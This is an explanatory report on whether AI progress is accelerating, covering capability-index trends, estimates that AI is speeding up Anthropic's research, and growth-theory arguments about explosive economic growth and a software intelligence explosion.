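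The boost from reinforcement learning could also be temporary. Developers started from a low base and could scale up this kind of training quickly, much as they did with training compute in the early 2010s. *METR Time Horizons* discusses a case in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven months. Models would still end up with time horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, the same lasting effect as a one-time jump of about two years of progress.

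The ECI showed little sign of such a slowdown in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 162.5, slightly above the reasoning trend. No model in Epoch's table beat it over the next two months, but the best of them stayed within the range Epoch expected for the next record-setting model.

### Anthropic's faster slope

Anthropic uses the slope of its own version of the ECI to watch for signs that AI is speeding up its research. In the public version of an August 2026 report, it said that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the report.

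In November, METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

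Anthropic had concluded in September that a one-time jump explained its high scores that spring. In its assessment, METR disputes that a jump alone is enough, but the data are consistent with both. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the points well.

Epoch's public table, which doesn't use Anthropic's internal data, shows a similar change. Anthropic's models' scores rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then rose about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratio falls to 1.4 if the comparison ends six weeks later with Claude Opus 5, which scored slightly lower.

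The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had, in METR's words, "multiple plausible interpretations."

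In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested instead that Anthropic's later break could be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had seen about a year earlier. On this account, the industry's 2024 break was mostly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no comparable speed-up that year. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, but at different times. Nobody had attributed the 2024 break to AI coding assistants, which were much weaker then.

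A combined trend can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd points out that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic's about 10x, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the revenue increased.

If Anthropic's break came simply from reinforcement learning arriving late, its progress should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, and OpenAI, which also has capable coding agents, should speed up a second time. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. As of June 2026, however, Epoch still described the industry's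 frontier since the first reasoning models with a single straight line.

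## What growth theory predicts if AI replaces human labour

Trends in AI models cannot show how the economy would respond to AI that does most human work, because no such AI exists yet. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used theory instead of fitting trend breaks to AI data. They replaced human labour with AI in the models economists use to explain past growth, and worked out how fast output would grow.

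They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Measuring from the peak excludes a rapid recovery after a disaster. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. At 30% a year, it would double in under three years.

### When output can buy more workers

An economy can turn output into more machines by investing it, but it cannot invest its way to a larger human workforce. AI that substitutes for workers would remove that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument starts from a simple equation:

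Y = A × K^β

Y is output and A is productivity, which rises as people find better ideas. K is everything that investment can add to, now including AI workers. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output, as a second identical set of factories and workers would. Productivity grows with research investment I:

(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is hyperbolic if λ/φ + β exceeds 1.

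To see why, suppose output doubles and the economy keeps investing the same shares of it in K and research. K eventually doubles, which multiplies output by 2^β. Research spending also doubles, which in the long run multiplies productivity by 2^(λ/φ). If β + λ/φ is greater than 1, the two effects together more than double output again, and growth speeds up.

Erdil and Besiroglu take λ/φ to be 0.32, from a 2020 study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so β must exceed 0.68. They consider this condition easy to meet, since most estimates for labour and capital together are well above 0.68. However, Erdil and colleagues later called the statistical evidence linking the usual measure of research effort to economy-wide productivity "remarkably weak" in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). If λ/φ were actually 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9.

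The second argument is that the stock of digital workers could grow so fast that output explodes even with fixed technology. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Hardware to match one worker would then cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and an economy that invested 20% of its output, a share many Western countries have saved, could grow 30% a year.

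The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as the high end, the economy would have to invest all its output. Falling chip prices would ease this, since the price of a given level of performance halves about every two and a half years. The 20% figure also ignores wear and obsolescence. If equipment lost 30% of its value each year, the required investment rate would be 40%. The 40% figure is probably more realistic for AI workers, because the hardware estimate assumes that chips last three years.

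### A jump that looks like acceleration

Economists distinguish growth effects, which change the growth rate permanently or for a long time, from level effects, which raise output once and leave later growth unchanged. In the third argument, AI has only a level effect, but one so large that growth is explosive while output rises to its new level.

Suppose AI can cheaply do every task except a fraction f. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is a negative number, and a more negative ρ means that a shortage in one task holds back the others more. If 10% of tasks stay unautomated and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. A factor of ten comes from moving people and equipment into the remaining tasks, so that each gets ten times as much as before. The other factor of ten comes from the automated tasks no longer limiting production.

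A 100-fold rise in output spread evenly over 10 years is growth of 58% a year. Over 17.5 years it is 30% a year, and over 40 years it is 12%. But growth would probably be uneven. If AI automated the same number of tasks each year for 40 years, until 10% were left, output in this model would grow about 5% in the first year and 33%, 40% and 50% in the last three. Growth from automation would then stop.

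Up to that point, output would follow a hyperbola that approaches infinity in year 44, when the last task would disappear. An analyst with only the first 40 years of data could not tell this one-off rise from the start of endless acceleration.

The 100-fold figure assumes that AI supplies practically unlimited effort on automated tasks. If it supplied only nine times the present effort, output could rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million human-equivalent workers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used a different method, based on how much text OpenAI's hardware can generate. They estimated that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems.

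Stronger bottlenecks would reduce the effect. If a quarter of tasks stayed unautomated and ρ were −2, output would rise only eightfold, and growth would average 30% only if the change took less than eight years. Philippe Aghion and other economists warned in 2018 that essential tasks that are hard to improve could hold growth down even when AI does nearly everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this mechanism but think such severe bottlenecks are unlikely, because studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the US suggest that ρ is between −1.2 and −0.14. However, those studies describe today's economy and may not apply to one in which AI does most of the work.

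### Objections and the verdict

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections, one of which is that governments might restrict large training runs or keep AI out of certain jobs. They reply that the gains from AI would make any global agreement hard to maintain, and that better algorithms and cheaper chips would make training harder to police. They point to England, which began trying in the 1780s to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether governments can limit its use at home, as many have done with nuclear power.

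Growth could also run into inputs that investment cannot increase, such as land and energy. Erdil and Besiroglu put the sunlight reaching Earth at about 1,000 times the energy people use, and say built-up land could expand nearly 100-fold. A 100-fold expansion would allow about 17 years of growth at 30% a year, so these limits seem more likely to end explosive growth than to prevent it. The time needed to build factories and power stations may limit growth sooner. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of around 15%, and explosive growth of 30% would be twice that peak.

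Automation might be slow, particularly for physical work. Drawing on earlier studies, Erdil and Besiroglu found that AI that can do everything could plausibly require at most ten orders of magnitude more training compute than AI that noticeably affects the economy. They think closing that gap would take 30 to 40 years at most. It would take about nine years if training compute kept growing 5x a year and better algorithms kept multiplying effective compute by another 2.7x a year, but compute growth may slow around 2030.

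The other objections are:

- companies may not trust AI enough to deploy it widely
- research may prove harder than expected
- official statistics may miss the growth
- people may prefer goods and services from other people
- earlier technologies such as electricity did not speed up growth
- physical laws limit production

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to the prediction of explosive growth. They give regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation, untrustworthy AI and faulty statistics a 10–33% chance each of blocking it, and the other four 1–10% each. If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between about 9% and 57%. They argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which raises that chance. For example, if AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, it will help get around several bottlenecks at once.

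They judge explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AI arrives that can do most or all tasks. They consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low, but also warn against high confidence because the models have never been tested on such an economy.

### One accelerating curve or several shifts

Erdil and Besiroglu also use history as evidence. For thousands of years, better technology fed more people, who came up with more ideas, so the workforce did grow with output. Their model implies that growth should have accelerated during that time and stopped accelerating once population growth slowed.

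In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) fitted such a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. In the preferred estimate, each doubling of output multiplied the growth rate by about 1.5. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman sees this as a sign that the steady growth of the past two centuries may be less stable than it looks, rather than as a literal forecast.

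A similar extrapolation has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy.

The older data may be too poor to establish a curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced one influential set of population estimates, covering 10,000 to 400 BCE, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long-running hyperbola. Replying to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano objected that a series of separate growth rates needs more parameters, and that growth accelerated continuously after 1500, a period with better data.

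Roodman partly agreed with Garfinkel. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he reported that the model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. Growth may therefore have accelerated in episodes.

If growth sped up in separate episodes, another could still follow. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described history as three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, with growth much faster in each than in the one before. According to Roodman, Hanson's extrapolation gives a fourth period in which output doubles within days or weeks, but three periods are very little to extrapolate from. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* more cautiously suggests that growth may stay slower than a continuous curve implies until a new and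 possibly much faster period begins.

Some economists doubt that growth is even exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, so its percentage growth slowly falls. These amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found the same pattern in professional forecasts. This counts against assuming that productivity gains get larger as productivity rises. But none of the data come from an economy that could expand its workforce by buying AI, so they test the theory's account of the past better than its prediction about AI.

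### Returns to research on AI software

The feedback condition is stricter for AI software on its own. With hardware fixed, doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, but nothing else grows. Progress therefore accelerates only if λ/φ, the returns to research effort, is above 1 without a contribution from β. This is equivalent to r > 1 in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where r = 1 + λ − φ.

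Epoch AI's researchers have estimated these returns several times. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data. Their 90% intervals were 0.8 to 2.4 for computer vision and 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, a type of optimisation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats these results as inconclusive but reason enough to prepare for hyperbolic growth in software.

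*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the three fields, Chan and colleagues calculated that once AI did all the research, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months.

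That calculation leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the input to AI research. If compute stopped growing, the effective returns would fall by two thirds, putting all the estimates below 1. Their estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute is about 0.96 before this correction. Replacing their figure for algorithmic progress, about 3x a year, with the newer estimate of 6x would raise that to about 1.6 before the correction and 0.5 after it.

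The correction assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. If they can't, a software explosion won't happen, however high the returns are. In intermediate cases, AI research could speed up greatly and then level off. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows that under one mild assumption about the bottleneck (ρ = −0.2), even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

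Chan and colleagues add that past estimates may be too high because they come from years when rapid growth in compute made some algorithms more useful. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, so the true figure could be higher.

More copies of an AI may also be a poor substitute for a more capable one. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), research capacity ultimately depends on how fast effective compute grows or how fast the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks, whichever is slower. Running a million more AI researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same human decision.

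### Investment and output so far

A growing economy could relieve the compute bottleneck by paying for more chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models this wider loop. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which automates more tasks and so raises output. Part of the extra output pays for further investment. Building up capital too quickly adds costs, which slows the loop.

GATE lets users test different assumptions, but some of its simplifications affect the results. In the basic version, a planner who knows the future chooses how much to invest, so investment probably rises faster than it would if companies decided under uncertainty. The model also leaves out data shortages, which could slow AI, and productivity growth from sources other than AI, which would add to output.

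As of late 2026, world output is not growing explosively. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because AI cannot yet do most jobs and a level effect could bring most of its growth near the end of automation. Investment might give an earlier signal. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, 70% of investment goes into AI workers. In the 2019 US economy, which they used to set the model's values, that share would have been about $2.8 trillion a year. Companies may spend roughly $1 trillion on AI capital worldwide in 2027.
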